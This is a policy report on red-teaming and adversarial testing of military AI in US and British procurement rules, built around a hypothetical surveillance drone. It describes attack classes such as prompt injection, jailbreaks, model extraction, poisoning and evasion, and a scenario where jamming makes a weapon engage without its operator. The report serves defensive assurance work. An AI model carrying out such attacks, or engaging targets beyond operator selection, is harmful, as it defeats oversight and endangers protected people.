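# Red-teaming and simulated cyberattacks in the testing of military AI

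## What red-teaming is and what defence bodies ask of it

Red-teaming means authorising a group to act as an adversary so that the owners of a plan, network or machine learn where it fails before a real enemy does. Armed forces first used it on war plans and later on computer networks. They now use it on artificial intelligence, including software that recognises vehicles in drone video, language models that summarise intelligence, and self-driving ground vehicles. Defence organisations want assurance from these tests that a system will keep working under attack and will stay within law and policy.

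### From war games to AI

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the term "red-teaming" to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812. Blue pieces stood for Prussian forces and red pieces for the enemy. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, kept the colours in the simulations it ran for the US government during the Cold War, with red standing for the Soviet Union.

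Two rather different jobs, both called red-teaming, grew out of this. Some red teams question their own side's plans. Israeli intelligence set up a unit called Ipcha Mistabra ("the opposite side") after the 1973 Yom Kippur War, which its analysts had failed to predict. The Pentagon formed red-team units after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and the US Army began teaching officers at Fort Leavenworth to challenge planning assumptions. A handbook excerpted by OODA Loop, a security news site, places these "decision support" teams at levels from combatant commands down to brigades.

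Other red teams break into computers. The National Security Agency (NSA) pioneered such teams in the 1980s, when it had independent evaluators attack classified systems as an intruder would. By December 2011, according to the Federation of American Scientists, an Army regulation authorized certified teams to enter military networks remotely from the public internet. *DoD Cyber Red Teams* (2024), a Department of Defense instruction, requires a team to have certification from the NSA and accreditation from US Cyber Command before it operates across the department's networks.

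AI red-teaming, the adversarial probing of an AI system for security faults, harmful behaviour or both, came much later. Majumdar and colleagues recall that when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, few people in AI knew the term unless they had worked in the military or in cybersecurity. Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted what was then the largest AI red-teaming exercise.

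US defence bodies use a definition of red-teaming that predates the AI boom. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary entry *red team* describes people "authorized and organized to emulate a potential adversary's attack or exploitation capabilities" against an organisation's security posture. They aim to improve security by demonstrating what successful attacks do and what works for the defenders, known as the blue team. NIST's *Red Team Blue Team Approach* adds that the blue team typically defends over a significant period and in a representative operational setting. A researcher who attacks a model alone in a laboratory meets only part of the definition, because there is no blue team to observe.

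DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, repeats NIST's definition in *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), which announces its SABER programme for operational AI red-teaming. DARPA doubts that existing findings show how well attacks on AI would work in real operations, because researchers have mostly demonstrated them with complete control over the data and access to the model's inner workings.

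### Four ways to test one drone

People use "red-teaming" loosely for almost any test that looks for problems, so it helps to use a single example. Suppose an army buys a surveillance drone. A vision model on board marks vehicles in the video. A language model at the ground station drafts a report from those marks, and an analyst reads the report and decides what to pass on.

A **vulnerability scan** is the cheapest test. Software checks the ground station's computers and lists known weaknesses, such as an operating system that nobody has updated. According to the Center for Internet Security (CIS), a scan only detects weaknesses, with at most some human effort to weed out false alarms. The army cannot learn from the list alone whether an intruder could use a weakness or what the intruder would gain.

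A **penetration test** goes on to check whether weaknesses can be exploited. NIST's entry on *penetration testing* describes assessors who work under specific constraints and try to defeat a system's security features. NIST's catalogue of safeguards, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, sets out the standard method. The testers first analyse the system with full knowledge of it, then identify potential vulnerabilities, then test which of these they can exploit. Before they start, all parties agree on rules of engagement, which are written limits on what the team may attack, what means it may use and when it must stop. On the drone, the testers might prove that the neglected computer gives them a way into the stored video.

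A **red-team exercise** targets the mission. NIST treats it as an extension of penetration testing that also examines how well the organisation defends itself, and allows attacks on people, for instance by email or telephone, as well as on machines. A red team facing the drone would start from an enemy's goal, such as getting a column of vehicles across a valley without the analyst reporting it. The team might alter how the vehicles look, interfere with the video link, plant text that misleads the language model, or talk a technician out of a password. It would also check whether anybody noticed. The main result is a mission effect, meaning a change in the outcome of the task. In this example, the outcome is whether the column crossed unreported.

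A **benchmark** is a fixed set of test items with known answers, such as ten thousand labelled images on which a vision model finds 94% of the vehicles. Benchmarks are good for comparing versions of a model, which red-team exercises do badly because a creative team rarely does the same thing twice. But a benchmark includes no adversary, and an enemy will look for cases like the 6% of vehicles the model missed rather than choose images at random.

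The Department of Defense gives its cyber red teams three roles. As acquisition testers, they attack systems that the military is still buying, and they may work openly with the systems' owners, which is close to a penetration test. As operational assessors, they work on live networks, and only a few trusted agents know what they are doing. As aggressors, they play the enemy in a training exercise and may disrupt the operation itself if the exercise controllers authorise it. A statement that a red team has tested a drone could refer to any of these roles, and each would support quite different conclusions.

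### Where the tests fit

All of this is part of test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), which checks that developers built a system correctly and that it does what its users need. A system can pass the first check and fail the second. The drone, for example, might find trucks at the range in the specification but send the analyst more alerts than one person can read. Majumdar and colleagues cite the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's view that AI red-teaming is a subset of TEVV, and they recommend pairing it with other testing.

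The US military splits its testing into developmental and operational stages, and cyber red teams can support both. Developmental testing happens while engineers are still building the system, to find faults and check that it meets its specifications. Operational testing puts real users in realistic conditions to see whether the system works in its mission. For the drone, that would mean soldiers flying it over terrain they have not rehearsed on, with an ordinary analyst at the other end.

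Guidance specific to AI is recent. The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), a manual for AI-enabled and autonomous systems, took effect in December 2024. Two department guidebooks on developmental testing followed, *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) in February and *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) in September.

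On its web page *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, the Department of Defense office behind the two guidebooks acknowledges that comprehensive testing has become challenging for many AI components and that the methods and tools are still emerging. In *Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems*, a briefing written in support of that office, Pomales and Charnetzki (2025) urge the department to stop thinking of testing as a single event and to treat it as a process that begins at the start of a system's life.

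Even with good test results, the drone's software needs an authorization to operate before it can run on a military network. This is an official's formal acceptance of the security risk of running the system there. The official judges that the remaining risk is tolerable, not that the software is free of faults. The decision covers only security risk, not whether the drone is useful or its use is lawful. Organisations must also maintain the authorization as threats, technologies and missions change, which NIST says they do through continuous monitoring.

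### What changes when the system has learned its behaviour

Ordinary software does what a programmer wrote, so when it fails, somebody can usually find the faulty line. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) explain in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* why this does not hold for AI. Several of them work at the Software Engineering Institute, a Carnegie Mellon University research centre that operates under a Defense Department contract. They observe that common software vulnerabilities tend to come from isolated mistakes, such as a misconfigured access control. A model's failures may instead come from particular pieces of training data whose influence appears only much later, and engineers cannot find the cause by reading the model's internals as they would source code.

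No one wrote the drone a rule for what a truck looks like. Its vision model learned a pattern from its training images, and the pattern may include things nobody intended, such as the colour of the road. A tester cannot inspect this pattern and has to infer it from the model's inputs and outputs.

Outputs also vary. Language models usually generate text with some randomness, so the same video marks can yield different reports. The vision model may well give the same answer to the same frame, but in flight no two frames are the same. Sinha and colleagues therefore recommend randomised tests under varying conditions. A few runs are not enough, because a fault with an independent 5% chance of appearing in each run still has about a 36% chance of never appearing in twenty runs (0.95^20).

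A small code change often closes a software vulnerability, but many well-known weaknesses in AI have no known fix. Adversarial examples, inputs altered so that an image classifier misreads them, are the best illustration, and they bear directly on the drone. Researchers have studied them for over a decade, and Sinha and colleagues judge that robustness has improved little. They concede that cybersecurity has unpatchable faults too, such as Spectre, a family of flaws in modern processors, and those in the protocol that routes traffic across the internet. Security engineers live with these by blocking specific known attacks, making attacks more expensive and adding other layers of defence. Sinha and colleagues want the same for AI, with designs that never depend on the model being perfectly secure.

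After a red-team event, the Department of Defense requires the receiving organisation to write a plan for how and when it will correct the findings. This requirement fits awkwardly with weaknesses in a vision model, which may not be possible to remove. The same instruction lets components accept or mitigate a vulnerability instead, and for these weaknesses those may be the only options. The useful part of the red team's report is then its account of how much harm the weakness can do.

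### Two claims that need separate evidence

Defence bodies want military AI to show both resilience and ethical performance. Resilience means that the system keeps working under attack, and ethical performance means that it stays within law and policy, including the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI. DARPA's programme manager says warfighters deserve AI that is "secure and resilient". *Safe and Effective* (2025), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), calls for rigorous methods to assure that AI and autonomous systems comply with military policy and technical best practice. Jin and Kapusta (2025), writing from the Defense Department and the research organisation MITRE, include both adversarial machine learning and legal compliance in their framework for claims-based assurance, in which developers state what a system will do and back each statement with evidence.

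Evidence that a system withstands attack does not show that it identifies targets correctly. Suppose a drone's vision model marks one ambulance in five as a military truck, in clear weather and with no enemy present. A resilience test compares performance under attack with performance without one. If the red team's attacks do not raise the error rate, the drone passes, even though it still misidentifies vehicles that the law of war protects.

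The claims can even conflict. A second drone might stop marking vehicles as soon as it detects tampering and hand the raw video to the analyst. It would score poorly on resilience, because an attacker could switch off its automation at will, but its designers may have chosen that behaviour to keep it within policy.

If a red team gets the drone to mark an ambulance as a target, that counts against both its resilience and its ethical performance under attack. A failed attempt is much weaker evidence, because it shows only that this team did not succeed with the means it had. A team that set out to hide a column of trucks learns almost nothing about whether the drone would target ambulances. NIST's definition focuses on security posture and does not mention law, so someone has to write legal limits into the exercise as things the team should try to make the system violate. Sinha and colleagues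 advise teams to bring in outside specialists, such as psychologists and chemists, when an engagement covers harms to people and society. For a targeting system, the obvious specialist to bring in is a military lawyer.

### A branch of cybersecurity, or something wider?

There is disagreement about how much of this is a red team's job. Sinha and colleagues argued in September 2025 that AI red-teaming is a specialised form of cyber red-teaming. Most AI systems are models wrapped in layers of ordinary software, and an attacker goes for the weakest part, whether that is the model or the software. A team that tests only the drone's vision model, or only its network, is therefore not imitating a real adversary.

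They support this with a review of 69 published papers on cyber red teams and 99 on AI red teams. None of the cyber papers described a team exploiting an AI component. All of the AI papers did, but none reported planning before the engagement, scanning, vulnerability analysis or the exploitation of conventional software. Cyber teams already have threat models based on real adversaries, rules of engagement, procedures for disclosing flaws and mature tools, and the authors think extending these would take fewer resources than reinventing them. The review covers only published work, and military red teams have good reason not to publish, so their practice may differ.

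The authors also answer the objection that AI differs in kind from software and that a cybersecurity framework would impose the wrong structure on a rapidly changing field. They reply that even if the systems differ in kind, the vulnerabilities do not. That is hard to reconcile with their own account of opaque failures and faults that have no patch. Their argument about attackers is better because it holds however strange the model is.

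Majumdar and colleagues, writing in July 2025, agree that current practice focuses too much on models and that AI red teams should learn from cybersecurity, though they warn that its methods may not transfer fully to systems that behave probabilistically. They argue that red-teaming began as a way to challenge a plan before anyone committed to it, and that testing a finished product misses that purpose. They divide the work into "micro-level" red-teaming of the model and "macro-level" red-teaming of the whole system across seven stages: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. At inception, the team should ask whether the problem needs AI at all, whom the system will affect, and what its owners must never let it do.

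The two papers differ in how much a red team may take as given. A team that follows the cyber model accepts that the army wants vehicles marked automatically and looks for ways an enemy could defeat the marking. Majumdar and colleagues would also have the team ask, before any contract, whether automatic marking is a sound answer to the army's problem and whether analysts will come to rely on it too much. Their paper proposes a framework but reports no trial of it, and a remit this broad has no obvious stopping point. However, the broader remit does catch missing requirements that a team with the narrower one can miss. If nobody decided at the start that the drone must never mark an ambulance, a later red team has no such limit to test.

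US defence organisations already have both cyber red teams, which the NSA certifies, and decision-support teams, which grew out of Fort Leavenworth. The 2024 instruction on cyber red teams covers networks, vulnerabilities and mission effects. It assigns the teams three roles, none of which is to question whether the military should buy a system.

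## Where red-teaming enters US defence procurement and deployment

No general US rule requires a red team to attack a military AI system before soldiers use it. Officials can ask for a red-team attack at several points between the first statement of need and deployment, and the rules for weapons require tests against a realistic enemy. Most other AI undergoes adversarial testing if someone involved insists on it. In *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, a paper for a Naval Postgraduate School symposium, Courtney (2026) concluded that neither Congress's latest defence act nor the defence department's 2024 manual on testing AI makes red-teaming a formal phase of model testing.

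Many of the rules are recent. Congress wrote several into the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2026, the annual defence policy law, which took effect on December 18, 2025. President Trump issued a memorandum on AI in national security, NSPM-11, in June 2026. Older department directives and manuals still apply. Some of these documents use the name Department of War, a secondary name for the Department of Defense since September 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

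The surveillance drone from the previous section, whose vision model marks vehicles and whose language model drafts reports, can serve as an example of a product going through US defence procurement and deployment.

### The requirement

A purchase starts with a requirement that states what the drone must do. Later tests check the drone against that requirement, so its wording largely determines whether anyone will play the enemy. If the drone must find 90% of vehicles in daylight, testers need only some trucks and a sunny afternoon, but if the requirement specifies vehicles whose crews are trying to hide, testers also need people to hide the trucks.

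For an unarmed system, this choice falls mostly to the service that wants the system and the office that manages the purchase. Section 1533 of the NDAA should eventually narrow that choice. It directs the Secretary of Defense to set up a cross-functional team to write a department-wide framework for assessing AI models. According to the Congressional Research Service, the framework must include standards for model performance, testing procedures, security requirements and compliance with the department's ethical principles. A programme office could then take its security tests and ethical limits from one document. Courtney gives June 2026 as the deadline for the team and June 2027 for the framework, so the framework will be of little help for a drone that enters procurement before then.

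Current projects suggest that offices do not always fill the gap themselves. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials on ten of the department's more than 300 AI projects. Officials on four of the ten said their requirements did not align with the department's Responsible AI tenets, six guidelines from 2021, as KJZZ reported in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The sample is small and some projects were at an early stage, so the share across the department could be quite different. But the tenets have little force. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that they are in a memo, not a department instruction. The office that helps programmes apply them had filled three of its ten authorised posts as of February.

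An unarmed drone cannot really fail at this gate. If nobody writes an adversary into the requirement, the purchase goes ahead without one.

### The contract and access for testers

The contract determines what the vendor hands over, which limits what a red team can do later. With only the finished drone, the team can show it objects and observe its output. With the model's weights, the learned numbers that control its behaviour, the team can calculate which changes to a truck's appearance are most likely to fool it. Training-data records let the team look for poisoned images in the data itself. Logs help it work out whether a vehicle column got through because the model missed it or because the analyst ignored an alert.

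Section 1513 of the NDAA covers most of this material, but for a different purpose. In *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), the U.S. Congress ordered the Secretary to write a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for AI that the department acquires. It extends to source code, weights, development methods, training data and even the software that evaluates a system's trustworthiness. The framework has to deal with:

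- insider threats and staff training
- supply-chain risks, including counterfeit parts and data poisoning
- adversarial tampering
- theft or accidental exposure of systems and data
- continuous monitoring and incident reporting

The Secretary must then amend the department's purchasing regulations, or take similar action, to require contractors to follow the framework. The strictest requirements are for the most capable systems, whose protection should resemble that of national security systems. Congress also told the Secretary to weigh the security benefits against the effect of slowing AI development, so a vendor who finds a requirement too burdensome can cite the statute in objecting to it.

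All of this makes the vendor guard the drone's weights. It does not make the vendor show them to an Army red team.

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), the president told agencies to ensure, through contract clauses or other means, that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. The limit on modifications is useful to testers because a red team's findings apply to the version it attacked. If the vendor could replace the vision model a month later without telling the government, nobody would know whether the findings still held.

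Neither section 1513 nor NSPM-11 gives government testers a right to weights, logs or training records, so access depends heavily on what the programme office negotiates. Courtney writes that the government often buys AI as a commercial item and accepts the vendor's licence, which may restrict use to particular programmes, users or environments. A licence written for Army analysts could leave an outside red team without permission to use the product.

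By contrast, the department's testing manual, which Courtney quotes, requires government test data to be independent of the contractor's training data. Testers can hardly confirm that without knowing what the vendor trained on. Courtney wants every AI contract to require a Data Card and a Model Card. The Data Card would record where the training and test data came from, how people labelled it and what it lacks. The Model Card would record the model's design, origin, performance and known biases. He also proposes a standard clause giving every part of the department the right to use, modify, test and redeploy a model.

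The department has already adopted firmer terms for AI tools that help write software. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction that took effect on September 8, 2026. For proprietary software, vendors of approved tools must let designated authorities audit and monitor the tools' use, and must guarantee that government data and prompts will not train outside models. Development teams must record the models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test software. On the drone project, these terms would cover a coding assistant that helped write the ground station's software, but would not open the vision model to inspection.

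If a vendor refuses access before signing, the programme office can choose another vendor or accept a shallower test. After signing, the office must rely on the remedies in the contract. NSPM-11 orders agencies to end contracts with companies whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with its policies, so one failed red-team test would not trigger this requirement. The memorandum also allows waivers of up to a year.

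### Developmental testing

Testers now have access to the drone, or at least to parts of it. The programme manager can bring in a cyber red team as an acquisition tester. According to Courtney, the 2024 manual divides AI testing into three stages: the model alone, the integrated system, and operational use. For the drone, testers run the vision model on images it was not trained on, then connect it to a real camera and video link, then give the complete drone to soldiers.

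Courtney worries most about what the model stage checks, because a model can be robust to inputs unlike its training data and still fail against an attacker who searches for its particular weaknesses. The drone's vision model, for example, might cope with snow it has never seen but fail when an attacker studies the model and picks the pattern that hurts it most. He warns that security rules and performance testing are separate, so the department could field AI that works well in its mission but fails under deliberate attack.

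Timing is also a problem. Red teams have reason to attack a model early, because retraining it is much easier before engineers have built a drone around it. *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025), a Military.com report, describes a GAO review that found the Defense Department's general test policies not fully consistent with leading practices such as involving testers early and testing in repeated rounds.

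Section 1534 of the NDAA may give testers a place to run their tests. It directs the Secretary to create a task force that will develop AI sandboxes, which are isolated and controlled computing environments, and set standard requirements for them across the department. The Congressional Research Service lists their purposes as experimentation, training and development. It does not list red-teaming, but an isolated environment would suit it because a malicious model file or planted prompt could do no damage outside. However, a sandbox would be a poor substitute for the whole drone, because it would probably hold the two models but not the radio link, the weather or a tired analyst.

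When the drone fails at this stage, engineers can retrain the model, add a safeguard around it or narrow the conditions in which soldiers may use it. The programme office can also change the requirement. Sections 1512 and 1513 set no attack success rate above which a system has failed, so the office has to choose one beforehand or argue afterwards about whether the system failed.

### Authorization to operate

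The official who decides whether the drone's software may run on a military network can ask for adversarial test results before accepting the risk. The vendor then has to supply enough evidence for the official to judge the software. If the official is not satisfied, they can refuse or impose conditions.

Section 1512 of the NDAA bears most directly on this decision. In *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), the U.S. Congress gave the Secretary 180 days to develop and implement a department-wide policy on the cybersecurity and governance of AI. The policy must cover security throughout a system's life, industry frameworks, workforce training, and standards for governance, testing, auditing and monitoring. It must also address threats specific to AI, and Congress named seven:

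| Threat in section 1512 | What the attacker does |
|---|---|
| Model serialization attack | Hides malicious code in the file that stores a trained model |
| Model tampering | Alters the model itself |
| Data leakage | Gets sensitive data out of the system |
| Adversarial prompt injection | Plants text that makes a language model follow the attacker's instructions |
| Model extraction | Copies a model, for instance by querying it many times |
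| Model jailbreak | Gets a model to ignore its built-in limits |
| Supply chain attack | Gets in through a component from an outside supplier |

The list suits the drone's language model better than its vision model. It names neither evasion attacks, such as repainting a truck so that the model misreads it, nor data poisoning. Data poisoning appears in section 1513, although the Congressional Research Service's summary puts it under section 1512. Congress wrote "including" before the list, so the department is free to cover both. But an official who checked only the seven listed items could clear the drone without testing whether it misreads a repainted truck.

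Courtney reports that authorization routinely takes three to six months or longer in all three services he studied, but the department's January 2026 strategy calls for new commercial models to be in use within 30 days of public release. In the Army, approval on the main network also does not carry over to equipment in the field, so the drone's ground station might need one assessment for a server at headquarters and another for a laptop in a truck. Section 1521 of the NDAA adds mandatory timelines for officials who authorize cloud-hosted services.

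The department has gone further for weapons that shoot down drones. A department release, which The St. Kitts Nevis Observer reprinted as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, tells approving officials to treat delay as an operational risk and to reuse earlier test data for comparable systems. They are to grant interim or conditional approval when testing supports a finding of low or manageable risk. An official who denies a request must explain why in writing, but the release mentions no such duty for approvals, which could push a hesitant official towards approving. Programmes still have a reason to have good test results ready, because interim or conditional approval depends on them.

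### Operational testing and fielding

Once soldiers and an analyst are using the drone, a red team can attack the mission, and a blue team may or may not detect the attack. Service test authorities run much of this work, and the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees major programmes. Under section 1507, the Secretary must certify specified facts to Congress before eliminating certain red teams that support operational tests.

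Each service decides for itself how much red-teaming is enough. Courtney found no joint standard for the statistical methods, sample sizes or adversarial scenarios that testers need at a given level of risk. In his example, the Air Force has a model that predicts faults in aircraft engines. If the Navy wanted to adapt it for ship turbines, its testers would not have to read the Air Force's evidence. The same would apply to a red-team report on the drone. Repeating the work wastes effort, though a second team with different habits might well find something the first one missed.

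The organisations that test these systems are also changing. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* identifies one new office as the place to watch for developmental testing of unmanned systems and a joint task force for operational testing. Both are part of a push to create an Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the department wants the command to reach initial capability by October 1, 2027. A pending Senate bill would give a similar command its own authority over operational tests. If that command also influenced what the military bought, it would have some incentive to pass the drones it tested.

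If a system performs poorly in operational testing, the result goes to the officials who decide whether to field it. They may still field an unarmed drone, with limits on its use. Testing should continue after fielding, because the enemy will adapt and the vendor will update the models. According to Courtney, the 2024 manual requires programme managers to have processes for detecting and responding to changes in performance. Yet three of the ten officials in the GAO survey did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment.

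### If the drone carries a weapon

The rules become much more demanding if the army buys an armed version of the drone that can dive onto a vehicle. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, covers weapons with autonomous and semi-autonomous functions. It excludes unarmed platforms, so it does not apply to the surveillance drone, even if an analyst's report leads directly to an air strike.

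The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, after activation, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Both kinds must go through developmental and operational testing, whatever purchasing route the programme takes. The tests must provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as expected in realistic conditions against adaptive adversaries who take countermeasures. They must also show with sufficient confidence that it will complete an attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or request operator input, and that it is robust enough to minimise failures and their consequences.

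The directive does not use the term "red team", but a programme would probably need something like one to test against an adaptive adversary, since a fixed row of decoys does not adapt. The directive's definition of failure also includes hostile causes such as cyberattacks, infiltration of the supply chain, jamming, spoofing and decoys. It calls for unintended engagements to fall to "acceptable levels" while the weapon still meets its mission objectives, but does not give a number for those levels.

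Programmes must run repeated cyber tests, analyse unexpected behaviour and confirm that they can quickly reprogram a weapon's algorithms with new data. If the system changes again after initial operational testing, they must check that critical safety features have not degraded.

Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. For the first approval, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff check the design and the test plans. The plans must provide for realistic conditions, including possible enemy action, and the design must account for risks to people and objects that are not targets. For the second, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research and engineering, and the three officials review the test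 results. They also verify that the AI's use will follow the ethical principles and that lawyers have completed a review.

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this review in urgent cases, although the waiver does not cover the directive's separate testing duties. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the review, as are several defensive and non-lethal uses. The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends on how the military intends to use a weapon as well as on what it can do. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of Altius, a drone from the defence company Anduril that can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023, however, that an operator makes the final decision to attack. A red team should test whether jamming or tampering could make a weapon like this choose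 a target without the operator.

To judge the result, the team would need to know exactly what the operator had selected. In a hypothetical example from Just Security, an army sends a swarm against a particular formation of tanks, but the tanks scatter before it arrives. Under the directive, a general class of target, such as one model of tank, is not a specific target group, but the directive does not specify whether the swarm may pursue the scattered tanks individually. A tester could therefore record the same attack as a success or as an unauthorised engagement.

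### What NSPM-11 adds

The president signed NSPM-11 on June 5, 2026. Its four policy pillars are adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. The assurance pillar requires AI across the national security agencies to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and to comply with law and policy. Agencies must use "rigorous security and functionality measures", including test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). The White House defines robustness as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, including outside the intended operating conditions. Those circumstances could include an enemy, but the definition does not mention one, so a programme might try to satisfy it by showing that a drone performs well in snow.

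Much therefore depends on the testing methods. The memorandum gives the Director of National Intelligence and the Secretary of War, acting through the NSA director, 120 days to submit standard TEVV methods for AI. Two White House officials will review the methods, which will be published only "where appropriate". They could therefore include detailed red-teaming requirements that outsiders cannot read.

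A narrower provision mentions red-teaming by name. Within the same 120 days, defence, energy and intelligence officials must develop partnerships with willing companies to help secure the most advanced American AI. These partnerships "may include" joint red-team exercises, along with sharing threat intelligence and vetting staff. The main purpose is to protect the companies' technology, for example from rivals who train a copy on a model's outputs. Such an exercise might find a flaw in the language model behind the drone's reports, but it would not show whether the flaw matters to an analyst at the ground station.

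The AI test range will also take time. NSPM-11 calls for a plan for computing resources within 90 days, and says the plan should include a test range for national security uses if Congress provides the money.

The memorandum also ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by September 3, 2026, and annual reviews after that. In July, Just Security described the update as pending. No reissued directive had appeared in news coverage by December 2, three months after the deadline, but one may exist, since the Pentagon can post directives without announcing them. The latest known version is from January 2023.

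### Deadlines and guides in force

The table lists the main duties and what is known about each as of early December 2026. "Not checked" means that the document may or may not exist, not that the department missed the deadline.

| Duty | Source | Due | Published by December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI security policy | Section 1512 | June 16, 2026 | Not checked |
| Report to Congress on AI security practices | Section 1512 | August 31, 2026 | Not checked |
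| Security framework and purchasing rules | Section 1513 | No date set | Not checked |
| Status update to Congress | Section 1513 | June 16, 2026 | Not checked |
| AI assessment team | Section 1533 | June 2026, according to Courtney | Not checked |
| AI assessment framework | Section 1533 | June 2027, according to Courtney | Not yet due |
| AI sandbox task force | Section 1534 | Date not checked | Not checked |
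| Update of Directive 3000.09 | NSPM-11 | September 3, 2026 | Nothing found in news coverage; Pentagon's own list not checked |
| Computing plan, including a test range | NSPM-11 | September 3, 2026 | Not checked |
| Company partnerships, with optional red-team exercises | NSPM-11 | October 3, 2026 | Not checked |
| Standard TEVV methods | NSPM-11 | October 3, 2026 | Not checked; may stay unpublished |

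Courtney says the security framework is also due within 180 days, but section 1513 sets that deadline only for the status update.

The AI Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide is clearly still in use. The September 2026 software instruction relies on it and, for proprietary software, permits only AI tools that meet its security requirements and have formal cybersecurity approval. Courtney treated the 2024 testing manual as current in April 2026, and the GAO was still measuring projects against the 2021 Responsible AI tenets in October 2026. It is unconfirmed whether the two developmental-testing guidebooks from 2025 remain in force. Any of these documents could change soon, because NSPM-11 directs agencies to bring all relevant guidance into line with it and to review that guidance every year.

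### A proposal for a compulsory gate

Courtney, a Navy lieutenant, proposes making adversarial security testing a mandatory gate for every AI acquisition programme, so that it no longer depends on somebody insisting on it. The tests would fit within the process that the 2024 manual established. Testers would examine resistance to data poisoning, evasion, model extraction and, for generative systems, prompt injection. They would also check the origin and integrity of any pre-trained components. The results would go into the Model Card, so that an official reading about a drone's accuracy would find its weaknesses in the same document. The card would form part of an "AI bill of materials", a package of records that accompanies a model when one service passes it to another.

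This would cover evasion, which the seven threats in section 1512 do not. The change would be smaller for weapons, since Directive 3000.09 already requires tests against adaptive adversaries. It would matter most for systems like the unarmed drone, which can contribute to a strike without being a weapon.

However, Courtney puts the gate at the model stage, where a team could not test the video link or trick the analyst. An early attack on the model is useful, but it would not replace a red-team exercise on the whole system. The gate also fits badly with another of his recommendations, a certification scheme with three levels of risk. Low-risk tools such as chatbots would get automated approval within 72 hours, based on security scans and benchmarks. That leaves very little time for a human team, so the mandatory red-teaming of these tools would probably become an automated script.

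Courtney acknowledges that he has not estimated his framework's cost, and he expects the services to resist giving up control over certification. The gate would also need to be written into statute, because the January 2026 strategy created a board that can waive non-statutory requirements. Courtney does not say what result should stop a programme, so the drone's managers could run the attacks, record in the Model Card that most of them worked, and carry on to the next stage.

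## Adversarial testing in British, NATO and European defence rules

None of the main British, NATO and EU documents on military AI makes a red-team attack compulsory before soldiers use a system. Britain comes closest, because its defence ministry requires project teams to analyse how an enemy might interfere with an AI system and to report known weaknesses. NATO members have agreed on principles, and in late 2024 a NATO board was still working on a certification standard. The most detailed EU text is advice that does not bind defence ministries.

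### Britain

The British rules are in the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually called JSP 936. It uses "must" for compulsory actions and "should" for good practice that teams ought to follow as far as they can. Part 1, the directive, is public. The guidance in Part 2, including a toolkit for assessing ethical risk, is not available to the public, according to the AI Knowledge Tree, a website made with the ministry's science laboratory, Dstl.

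JSP 936 covers far more than weapons. Its examples include object-recognition software for surveillance, so it would apply to the unarmed drone that the US directive on autonomous weapons leaves out. Several of its compulsory duties concern attacks. Project teams must:

- analyse reasonable security threats and vulnerabilities in the setting where the system will operate
- include in that analysis both conventional security risks and attacks on the AI itself, such as misleading inputs and poisoned training data
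- demonstrate that the AI behaves safely when it receives inputs outside its operational design domain, meaning the conditions it was designed for
- tell the risk owner about every known vulnerability that remains

A team could do the analysis at a desk. It would have to test the drone to demonstrate safe behaviour outside the design conditions, but it could use fog or snow for that test. Testing only in bad weather is harder to justify under another paragraph of JSP 936, which requires assurance to cover situations where the system may reasonably be expected to leave its design conditions. The ministry notes that enemy action may be one cause in many defence applications, and a drone programme would struggle to rule out an enemy trying to hide trucks from it. JSP 936 therefore arguably calls for some testing under attack, though not for a separate team that plays the enemy.

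The duty to report known vulnerabilities has a gap, because a team that never attacks its own system will know of few. A careless programme could therefore report fewer vulnerabilities than a thorough one, and the risk owner might wrongly conclude that the careless programme's system is more secure.

JSP 936 does not specify who should carry out an attack test. Developers must keep verification data separate from training data, and a separate team uses the verification data to check the model independently. If a supplier's evidence falls short, ministry staff may have to find extra people to fill the gap. Contracts "should" consider access to data and algorithms as well as models, so British testers could face the same access problems as American ones. Dstl researches military AI, and the government announced a Laboratory for AI Security Research in November 2024, but JSP 936 gives neither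 a role in testing or approving a system.

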